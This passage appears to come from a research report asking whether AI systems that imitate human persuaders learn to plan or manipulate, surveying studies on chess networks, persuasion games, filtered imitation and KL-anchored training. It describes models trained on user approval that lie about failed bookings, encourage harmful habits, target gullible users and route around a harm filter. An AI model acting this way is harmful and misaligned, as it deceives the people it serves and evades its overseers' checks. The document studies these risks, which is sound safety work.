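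One test is to block the usual route to a result and see whether the system finds another. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, note that a person who takes a six-hour flight to attend a three-hour wedding does not enjoy flights twice as much as weddings. If the flight is cancelled, a system that learned only to copy this traveller's actions will still go to the airport, while one that learned what the flight was for will look for a train. For a system that imitates salespeople, the test could use a customer who doesn't care about discounts because their employer is paying.

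Another test is to change the stated goal. If the company tells the system to sell the basic plan instead of the premium one, a goal-directed system should change the questions it asks and the facts it presents, as well as the product it recommends.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity for signs of planning. They train a probe, a small program that reads this activity, to predict a step the network has not yet taken. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so they then alter the activity and check whether the network's current action changes.

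A system that passes these tests chooses actions for their results, though it might be simulating someone who has the goal instead of having the goal itself. Passing also doesn't show that the system learned to plan by imitation. Wantlin and colleagues built a system that infers a demonstrator's goal from one demonstration and then pursues it. That system would probably look for the train, but it learned to reach goals by reinforcement learning.

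### Copying a learner's history

Imitation alone can produce a system that changes its behaviour to get a result. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained to copy reinforcement learners while they were still learning. In one task, an agent has 20 steps to find a hidden goal in a dark 9-by-9 room and observes only its own position. A learner wanders at first, and after many attempts it walks straight to the goal. The researchers saved whole learning histories, including the rewards, and trained the transformer to predict each of the learner's actions, $a_t$, by minimising $-\log p(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$. This is the usual imitation loss, except that the transformer is given the whole history so far, $h_{t-1}$, as well as the current observation, $o_t$.

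The researchers then fixed the transformer's parameters and gave it new tasks. It explored, found the goal and did better on later attempts. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements, but the transformer came close to the best possible score when tested on arrangements it mostly hadn't seen. Laskin and colleagues' explanation is that a learner's actions improve over its history, so a model can predict them accurately only if it predicts the improvement too.

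They also ran something close to the changed-goal test. The transformer repeatedly chose among ten levers. The rewards favoured odd-numbered levers 95% of the time during training and even-numbered ones just as often in the test. A system that copied only how often its demonstrators pulled each lever would have kept to the odd numbers. The transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied.

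The result depended on what the recordings contained. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on finished experts, it failed to explore or improve in most settings. They also gave both networks recorded attempts by weaker players to start from. The network trained on experts stayed at roughly the level of those attempts, while the one trained on learners improved until it was nearly optimal. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of this field, also treats the choice of histories as the critical design decision.

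This partly answers the objection that imitation captures "Joe today" but not how Joe improves. Imitation can capture how he improves in small, repetitive tasks if the recordings show him improving and include the result of each attempt. A sales company may well have such recordings. If it trained a model on each new employee's calls in order, with the sales marked, the model might learn to drop a tactic that had stopped working and try another, even though its training never rewarded a sale. This seems much less likely if the company used only its best salespeople's calls and left out the results.

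Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, describe what the best possible imitator of such histories does:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_M p(M \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, M)$$

Here $x$ is the history so far and $M$ is a task the system might be facing, such as a particular position of the goal. The imitator averages what the learner would do in each task, giving more weight to tasks that fit the history better. The same kind of averaging made the counsellor's imitator press the wrong clients. But unlike the counsellor, the learner in the dark room had no private file. It found the goal using the same history that the imitator sees, and each new reward narrows the range of tasks to average over. A salesperson meeting a customer for the first time is in much the same position as that learner.

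Older versions of the method lose any events that no longer fit in the model's input. Ma and colleagues added a component that compresses older events into a short memory. To test it, they interrupted a lever task halfway through with meaningless steps. Afterwards, a model with a short input had to start exploring again, while the new model continued as well as the original algorithm, even when the interruption was four times as long as any in its training. An AI counsellor would need this kind of memory if a client returned after a month.

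Learning about another agent may be harder than learning about a room. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithm distillation in a cooperative cooking game. The imitators were trained on histories of games with partners that had learned by reinforcement, then tested with partners that followed hand-written rules. They often scored below a random baseline and barely improved with further play, even though each partner's way of playing stayed fixed. Customers should be harder still to learn about, because they react to the seller. But a large language model starts with far more information about people than these small networks had about their partners.

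### Chess networks that copy human moves

Chess games are a large record of the actions of people who plan. For *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in human games and never rewarded them for winning. Each network was trained only on games by players whose rating, a measure of strength, was below a set limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, which made them almost always choose the move they had given the highest probability. A network with a limit of 1500 did not play better than the players it imitated.

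The paper offers a simpler explanation than better planning for why the stronger networks outplayed the people they copied. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among six different mistakes. Each mistake then has a probability of 10%, so a network that always plays the most probable move avoids them all. At a temperature of 1, this advantage disappears. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact imitator then cannot outscore its best teacher, provided that all the teachers contribute equally in every situation.

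Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the same effect with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made different errors about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The paper also describes two other ways a model can surpass its teachers. The experts may write mostly about what they know best, or the model may combine facts that no single expert had all of. None of the three requires looking ahead. So an imitator that outsells everyone on its team may only have dropped each person's individual mistakes. It would keep any manipulative tactic that most of them shared.

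Researchers have less evidence on whether networks trained on human moves look ahead. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts the move a human of a given rating will play and is right 57.1% of the time. Maia-3 also learns to predict who will win, but its training does not reward it for winning.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the rating given to Maia-3 from 700 to 2500 without changing the network. At each rating, Litman removed the attention heads, which pass information between squares, one at a time and measured how much a chosen move's score changed. At higher ratings, the heads that most affected the score tended to be in later layers. For a knight move that attacks the king and queen together, the average position of these heads shifted 0.88 of a layer later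 in the eight-layer network.

If the network imitated stronger players by looking further ahead, the shift towards later layers might be larger for checkmates that take more moves. Litman found no clear difference between mates in one, two and three moves, and even blunders shifted towards later layers. The experiment didn't test look-ahead directly, so Maia-3 may still look ahead to some extent, but these results give no particular reason to think that it does so more when it imitates a stronger human.

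### Networks that copy a search

Chess programs plan more explicitly than people do. Stockfish, one of the strongest, examines many continuations before it moves. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers on Stockfish's judgements of positions and moves from 10 million games. The best transformer plays without explicit search and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that the same system rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues say that copying Stockfish perfectly is not yet possible.

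A network can thus gain much of a planner's strength through supervised training. But we can't tell from its strength alone whether it examines future moves internally or has learned to recognise a good move without looking ahead.

The best evidence from inside a chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, which trains by playing against itself, using a search that its own network guides. One part of the network learns to match how often the search examined each move, and another learns to predict the game's result. The first part therefore learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that improves as the network does. What Leela learns may not carry over to networks trained on human recordings.

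*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best move two turns ahead can be read from the internal activity of Leela, a chess network, with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. When the researchers disturbed the activity on squares that matter for those future moves, Leela became less likely to choose the right current move. A network trained only to match the results of a search can therefore learn to look ahead.

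*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the winning move but the network output a different, usually quieter one. The look-ahead still worked, but a learned bias toward safe play overrode it. The researchers recovered 71.7% of the solutions by pushing the network's activity away from that bias.

A model that imitates salespeople might behave similarly. It could represent the line most likely to rescue a sale and still say goodbye, because that is what salespeople usually did. This habit would protect the customer, but a little further training might weaken it. When Miłosz and colleagues gave a later version of Leela's network about 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The gains came from winning moves that it had already ranked second or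 third. It gained nothing on puzzles where it had originally assigned the solution a probability below about 5%.

The same paper explains why a move that suits a searcher may not suit its imitator. A searcher can start a complicated attack because it will search again on the next turn, but an imitator may copy the first move and then fail to find the second. A salesperson's imitator could likewise copy a clever opening question and not know how to use the answer.

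### Planning inside language models

Language models choose some of their words in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began a second line, they found activity that represented possible rhyming words to end it, such as "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line that led naturally to a different rhyme. The experiment provides evidence of planning from inside the model, and suppressing the planned rhyme is a small version of the blocked route.

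Predicting human verse would plausibly be enough to teach a model to plan rhymes, since the words a poet puts in the middle of a line depend on the rhyme at its end. But Claude had also been trained further after learning to imitate text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of later training. Planning a line of verse is also very different from planning what a customer will believe ten minutes later.

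*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. Everitt and colleagues first estimated what models could do on separate subtasks, then gave them a larger task that needed those abilities. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, and encouragement in the prompt helped only moderately. These were also finished models, the kind people use, so the results don't show what imitation contributed.

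### Persuading without a plan

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses games to test whether persuaders plan around what a listener knows and wants. Each game has three policy proposals, each with effects on three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the listener to choose one particular proposal. The listener does not know four of these effects and at first prefers a different proposal.

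The persuader has to be selective about what to tell the listener. Suppose the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A, and the listener starts with C. The listener will switch to A after learning that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If the persuader also mentions that B improves both speed and trust, the listener will choose B. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask or infer it.

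In the first experiment the listener was a bot that always chose the proposal best suited to its assigned values, given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and no amount of charm could move it. In the second, human listeners played the same role with assigned values. In the third, they used their own. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders won the following shares of their games:

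| Listener | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Human with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Human with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Human with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Human with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot in the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance. A persuader who states $n$ of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

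$$\frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

Of the $9^n$ equally likely sequences of facts, $7^n$ avoid the two facts that spoil the argument. The other two terms in the numerator remove the sequences that leave out either of the two facts that make it. Moore and colleagues found that the chance of making the argument without spoiling it peaks at 7.5%, for six facts. On average, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while humans disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1, finding out more before they disclosed facts. When o3 could see the bot's values and knowledge, it picked the right facts far more often than humans did. It could therefore work out what would persuade the bot, but was poor at finding out what it needed to know.

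o3's weakness hardly mattered with human listeners. In the second experiment's hidden condition, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues also calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after the same conversations. By that measure, o3 and the human persuaders would each have won 2% of the hidden games.

People were not necessarily fooled. In the second experiment, the listeners' choices always served their assigned values at least as well as the bot's would have, and served them better in 19% of games. Some games had an option that suited both sides, and people may have willingly moved to it, or done the persuader a favour when two options looked equally good. They also volunteered information that the bot would have withheld. In the third experiment, persuaders could try to change what listeners cared about, and in one conversation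 o3 seems to have argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

The comparisons with human listeners are less certain than those with the bot. o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions, and its 94% comes from 18 games. Moore and colleagues also excluded more than half the games in both later experiments, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match their values. o3 might have failed against the bot because it had trouble with long plans, or with such an unhelpful conversation partner, more than because it couldn't model minds. The tests used a version of o3 from April 2025, and current models may do better.

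The study shows that success at persuasion is weak evidence of a plan about the listener's mind. It doesn't show what imitation teaches, because OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning as well as on human text. An AI that imitates salespeople could sell very well without such a plan, using familiar arguments and plenty of facts. It could also deceive customers without one, by repeating lies it has learned.

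The human persuaders' behaviour matters even more for the critics' argument. The persuaders asked 6.1 questions per hidden game when the listener was a bot, but only 1.3 when it was a person with their own views. If everyday persuaders seldom plan around what a listener thinks, recordings of them contain little of that planning, and a model can predict what they say fairly well without learning to plan. Recordings of negotiators facing opponents who reveal little should contain more planning. An imitator could still pursue goals in a cruder way, by trying one argument after another until something works. The results on algorithm distillation suggest that imitation can teach this kind of trial and error, at least in simple environments.

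### An experiment on practitioners

No experiment described here trained a system only to imitate skilled persuaders and then tested whether it plans. To run one, researchers could start with a language model trained only to predict text, ideally text from before chatbots were common, because recent web pages include the output of models trained on rewards. They would ask skilled persuaders to recommend invented products and tell each one which product to favour, so that the persuaders' goals would be known and the model could not repeat sales pitches it had already read. They would then fine-tune the model on these conversations with supervised learning, stating each persuader's goal at the top, and have it talk to unfamiliar kinds of listener.

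Some of these listeners would already know the facts that practitioners usually lead with, so the usual approach would not work. Others would answer questions but volunteer nothing, as the rational bot did. The researchers would also give the model goals that no recorded practitioner had pursued with a similar listener. For comparison, they would train a second model on the same conversations with the stated goals shuffled, and a third on each practitioner's conversations and their results, in order.

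The first model has learned to plan from imitation if it asks what a listener cares about, picks facts to fit the answer, and does this for whichever product it has to recommend, while the shuffled model does not. If the first model keeps giving the usual arguments to people who have already heard them, it has mainly learned the practitioners' habits. The practitioners should talk to the same listeners, because a model that fails to plan where they also fail may simply be copying them accurately.

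## Copying successful persuaders compared with training on success

A company that wants to copy skilled persuaders will usually judge who is skilled by their results. It might keep only recordings of calls that ended in a sale, or only those of its best salespeople. The training can still use the ordinary imitation loss, but the choice of recordings depends on how customers reacted.

### Keeping only the calls that ended in a sale

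Filtered imitation is imitation learning that uses only the demonstrations that led to a desired result. In every 1,000 calls at the sales desk, salespeople use the fake midnight deadline in 200, and 60 of those end in a sale. They use the plain explanation in the other 800, and 80 of those do. The deadline therefore appears in 60 of the 140 successful calls, or 43%. If the company trains only on those 140, an accurate imitator will lie on 43% of its calls, although the salespeople lied on 20% of theirs.

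Suppose the company puts this imitator on the phones, keeps the calls that end in a sale, and trains a new imitator on those. The second imitator uses the deadline on 69% of its calls, and a third, made the same way, uses it on 87%. The sales rate rises from 14% for the salespeople to 19%, 24% and 27% for the three imitators, which gives the company a reason to continue.

Let $x$ be a way of handling a call, $S(x)$ the share of such calls that succeed, and $p$ the share of all calls that succeed. One round of filtering changes the frequency of $x$ to

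$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)\,S(x)}{p}$$

The false deadline succeeds three times as often as the plain explanation, so each round of training on successful calls triples its odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, 9:4 and 27:4. With enough rounds, the imitator would lie on nearly every call, as a system trained to maximise sales would. Each imitator would still lie no more often than the calls it learned from, but it would lie more often than the original salespeople.

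A single round can only do so much. $S(x)$ is never more than 1, so no way of handling a call can become more than $1/p$ times as common. At the sales desk, $1/p$ is about 7.1. The same limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one pattern of behaviour has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \le \log\frac{1}{p}$$

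With $p = 0.14$, the limit is 1.97. The actual divergence in the first round is 0.13, counting only the choice between the deadline and the plain explanation.

This limit gives little protection once the company repeats the cycle. Suppose salespeople threaten a customer on one call in 10,000, and a threat always produces a sale. Threats appear on about one call in 1,400 after one round and on 70% of calls after seven, if the company starts with enough recordings to include some threats.

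Choosing the best people can have a larger effect than choosing the best calls. Suppose again that one person in a team of five uses the deadline on every call and the other four never do. That person has the highest sales rate, so if the company trains only on its top performer, one round of training produces an imitator that lies on every call. This is still within the general limit that keeping a fraction $f$ of the recordings can make a habit at most $1/f$ times as common. Here the company keeps one fifth of the recordings, and the deadline becomes exactly five times as common, going from 20% of calls to 100%.

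Filtering can also help when results take time to appear. An AI counsellor's developer could wait six months, find out which smokers had stayed off cigarettes, and train only on the conversations with those smokers. This captures benefits that immediate scoring would miss, but it also favours whatever else kept people from smoking, including frightening them.

How often the imitator lies depends on which result the company uses to pick successful calls. Of every 1,000 customers, 60 buy after hearing the false deadline, 40 of them because of it. If those 40 all cancelled within a month and the company trained only on calls whose sales lasted, it would train on 20 calls with the deadline and 80 without. The imitator would then lie on 20% of its calls, the same rate as the salespeople, so the better measure of success would remove only the extra lying that came from training on all sales.

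### Spreading the habits of top performers

The customer-support assistant in *Generative AI at Work* seems to have spread top performers' habits. A system that learns from records of work can pick up what successful workers do, including habits they could not explain. In Employee Benefit News' *Generative AI boosts worker productivity 14%, study finds*, Lindsey Raymond, one of the study's authors, describes top agents who were already selecting for success themselves by keeping spreadsheets of phrases that worked well. Anyone who copies such an agent also copies the results of years of informal filtering, even without looking at outcomes.

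In the version of their study published in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report effects on quality as well as on issues resolved per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also more polite and less likely to ask for a manager.

These results provide little evidence about manipulation, because an agent who talks a customer out of a justified refund may also finish the call quickly and leave the customer in a good mood. The study also compared work with and without the assistant, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from learning from the best agents. An assistant that had learned from average agents might have helped beginners too.

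Customer satisfaction can rise without more problems being solved. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customer ratings but did not reduce how often customers came back within three days. A company that selected conversations for training by their ratings could therefore produce an AI that copies pleasantness more than problem-solving.

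### Copying persuasive dialogues and selecting persuasive replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tested filtered imitation and selection by a reward model in the same experiment. British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI that was trying to persuade them. The researchers made four versions each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. One version had only general chat training, another had supervised fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, a third had its replies selected by a reward model, and the fourth combined the fine-tuning with the reward model.

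For the fine-tuning, the researchers took conversations from an earlier study and dropped those held by the weaker models. A statistical model then predicted each participant's final attitude from their initial attitude, the issue, their age, their politics and other characteristics. The researchers kept the quarter of conversations in which people moved furthest beyond the prediction, about 9,000 in all. Comparing people with a prediction corrects for a problem that simple filtering would have with sales calls, where some customers had already decided to buy before they called.

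The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as the reward model, using 56,283 conversations from the earlier study. They cut each conversation off at different points and had the model predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict what the person would say next and how they would rate the conversation, which helped prevent overfitting. In the new experiment, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

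| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues | +0.26 points (p = 0.230) | +4.89 points (p < 0.001) |
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 points (p < 0.001) | −2.22 points (p < 0.001) |

These figures pool the two models, which moved attitudes by an average of 7.3 points without either method. The gain from fine-tuning could be due to chance. The gain from the reward model is nearly a third of the original effect, and it did not depend significantly on whether the model had also been fine-tuned. The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making the Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

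The two methods also had opposite effects on accuracy. The reward model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, and people heard more falsehoods. Across the study, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, but inaccurate claims did not seem to persuade people better than accurate ones. When the researchers told the large Llama to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The extra falsehoods were therefore probably a by-product of selecting replies packed with information, rather than a sign that the reward model had learned to favor false claims for their persuasiveness.

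Copying alone could explain the rise in accuracy after fine-tuning. The demonstrations came only from the more persuasive models in the earlier study, and among models with the same chat training, larger ones were reliably more accurate. The fine-tuned models may have copied the greater accuracy of the demonstrations along with their way of arguing, though the experiment did not test this.

These results don't show that filtered imitation is harmless, or that it barely works. All the demonstrators were AI systems, many with the same general chat training as the imitators, so they may have used few techniques that the imitators couldn't already use. Experienced human canvassers might have provided more. Selection by results may also have been too noisy to find the best conversations. Suppose the unexplained changes in attitude had a standard deviation of 20 points, and what the AI said accounted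 for 2% of their variance. The top quarter of conversations would then average about 25 points above the mean, but only half a point of that would come from better persuasion, so even a perfect imitator would gain only that half point.

The two methods also applied very different amounts of selection. Keeping the best quarter of conversations can make a habit at most four times as common. Using the reward model to choose the best of 12 replies can make a reply up to 12 times as likely, and this happened at every turn of conversations that averaged about seven turns. Several rounds of filtering would have made the comparison fairer.

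The reward model only chose among replies that the persuading model had already written, so retraining the persuading model on those predictions might have had a larger effect. But the reward model helped less with models that their developers had already trained extensively, adding an average of 0.63 points across several versions of GPT and Grok. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves less to choose from.

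Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained the persuader itself, using reinforcement learning to reward a language model when its messages moved another language model's stance towards a chosen position. Even a model with 3 billion parameters became significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other simulated listeners. The reward did not depend on whether the position was true. The setup allows persuasion by selective disclosure, without lies, so a check on factual accuracy might miss what such a system learns. But the experiment doesn't show how well the trained model would persuade people.

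### Training on users' approval

Repeated selection has had much worse results in simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a safety-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on the approval of simulated users. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations with another language model, which played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. Training then made the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

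They tried it in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use. The model learned to give it, and told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from work was a clever plan.
- **Bookings.** A booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
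- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying online gambling. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model almost never showed it outside the advice setting. This is less surprising given that keeping the best sixteenth can make a behaviour 16 times as common in the training data. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations could therefore become the norm in three rounds, if it appears in the sample at all.

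Most of these experiments used a method that learns from bad examples as well as good ones. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own best-rated conversations and repeated the cycle. This is filtered imitation in which the model supplies its own examples. The results were similar, although training was slower and less reliable. Copying conversations that users had rated highly was therefore enough to produce manipulation, without a special reinforcement learning algorithm.

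The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The others rated good advice highly. The model could read a short description of each user, and gameable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

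Selection can strengthen this kind of targeting, as the sales desk example shows. Salespeople used the deadline on 60% of calls with anxious customers and 10% of calls with everyone else. Suppose the deadline closes 40% of calls with anxious customers and 15% of the others, which keeps its average at 30%, while the plain explanation closes 10% of both. After one round of filtering, an imitator that can tell the two groups apart uses the deadline on 86% of anxious customers and 14% of the rest. Most of the additional lies are told to anxious customers, the group on which they work best.

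The model learned to exploit gameable users even without a description that called them gullible. In another run, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the first group even faster. When the opening information was identical, the model had to learn about users from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

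This narrow targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A company that checked an average sample of conversations would see mostly good advice.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but the booking assistant found another way to avoid bad ratings. Instead of lying that bookings had succeeded, it discouraged users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Repeated selection for good ratings had favoured a tactic that the filter missed. An imitator trained once on a fixed set of recordings would not go through this repeated selection.

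No real people took part in the experiments, and some of the settings were unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took the bad advice always enjoyed the result. The experiments show that selection for approval can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would reward it.

### Reinforcement learning with an imitator as its anchor

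The leading language models combine copying with training on results. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, then train it on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original imitator.

The trained model, $\pi$, maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the anchor, $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution to this problem:

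$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the reward for $x$. The formula multiplies the imitator's probability of each $x$ by a factor that grows with its reward. If $R(x)$ is the logarithm of the success rate $S(x)$ and $\beta$ is $1/n$, the result is exactly that of $n$ rounds of filtered imitation.

Suppose the company anchors its model to an exact imitator of its salespeople and gives a reward of 1 for each sale. With $\beta = 0.18$, the best solution uses the fake deadline on 43% of calls, the same share as after one round of filtering. With $\beta = 0.1$ it uses the deadline on 65%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ on 93%. The anchor slows the move towards lying but does not prevent it, because the salespeople already lie on some calls.

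*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes a further problem that arises even when the demonstrators never do the harmful thing. An imitator only approximates its demonstrators. Suppose no salesperson ever threatens a customer, but the imitator's training data don't rule threats out, so it gives them a probability of one in a thousand, which barely raises its imitation loss. A reward-trained model that threatens customers equally often incurs no penalty for diverging from the imitator. If it threatens a customer with certainty, the penalty is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. In both cases, its divergence from the salespeople themselves would be infinite.

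The problem should be worst in situations the imitator has never seen. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its demonstrators' behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. For any explanation of how the salespeople behave, there is a rival explanation in which they behave the same way until some new event, such as the first call from a customer in space, and then do whatever earns the most reward. The recordings fit both explanations equally well because the event has not happened yet. If the event and the reward are easy to describe, the rival explanation is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it some weight.

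If the rival takes 20 extra bits to describe, it keeps at least $2^{-20}$ of the original account's weight, or about one part in a million. A reward-seeking model can then switch to the rival's behaviour for a total penalty of about 14. Most of that penalty comes from the switch, however long the model goes on behaving that way. More recordings help very little, since there will always be simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe limit on the total penalty grows extremely slowly with more data.

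The researchers looked for a similar effect in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model trained to predict text, was the anchor and also played a student. A second system, based on the same model, played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. For each conversation of 256 tokens (fragments of text), the researchers gave the teacher a total budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for diverging from the anchor, instead of a fixed penalty.

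With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. Later ones used little, because Mixtral gives a high probability to silence once a conversation has gone quiet. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it managed this strategy only part of the time.

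With a budget of 10 nats, a trained model can always do something that the anchor, which imitates humans, would do only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep silent in this way, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from humans than from the anchor. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the anchor over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

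Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same limit on total divergence did not make the teacher behave more like the original model. With a limit of 10 nats, it was silent about as often as in shorter conversations, and with 20 nats it was silent more often. A low average divergence per word can therefore be misleading, because a model may depart sharply from the original at the start and diverge little afterward. An AI salesperson might use its allowed divergence to steer a call into an argument. The imitator itself would then predict hostile remarks, so making them would add little divergence.

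The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a reward-seeking model can exploit simple behaviour to which its anchor assigns a low but nonzero probability. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the teacher did not find it by working out how to maximise its reward in a new situation, as the agent in the theorem does. The proof also uses an ideal imitator that no real computer could run.

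Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the system close to a different model, a cautious imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure. As long as the imitator has not ruled out the true model of the demonstrator, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A system that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the demonstrator. If salespeople never threaten customers, the imitator gives threats a probability of zero, and any finite limit on how far the system can diverge from the imitator rules them out. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

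Even this anchor would do little to stop the system from using the midnight deadline. The salespeople use the deadline on one call in five, so a system anchored to them can use it on every call while diverging from them by $\log 5$, or about 1.6 nats, per call. This is true even if the imitator predicts the salespeople perfectly.

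## Whether demonstrations can be chosen or cleaned to leave manipulation out

The obvious remedy is to record only practitioners who influence people both well and honestly. If no salesperson in the recordings ever lied, for instance by inventing a deadline, an imitator would have no lies to copy, and a system anchored to that imitator would be penalized much more for lying. Defenders can therefore answer many of the critics' examples by proposing this remedy. However, the developer has to identify these practitioners and hope that copying their words also copies whatever kept them honest.

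### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a good test of the proposal because it is a skilled way of changing people's behaviour, and its founders explicitly distinguish it from trickery. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, for use in addiction counselling, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick.

The counsellor asks open questions, affirms the client's strengths, reflects back what the client has said, and sums up from time to time, but does not argue for change. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026), a review of the method for vets, explains that practitioners also learn to recognise "change talk", the client's own statements in favour of changing, and "sustain talk", statements in favour of carrying on as before. They reinforce change talk and respond to sustain talk with curiosity, because arguing against sustain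 talk tends to entrench it. Before giving advice, they ask what the client already knows and whether the client wants to hear more. One theory is that the method works because people come to believe what they hear themselves say.

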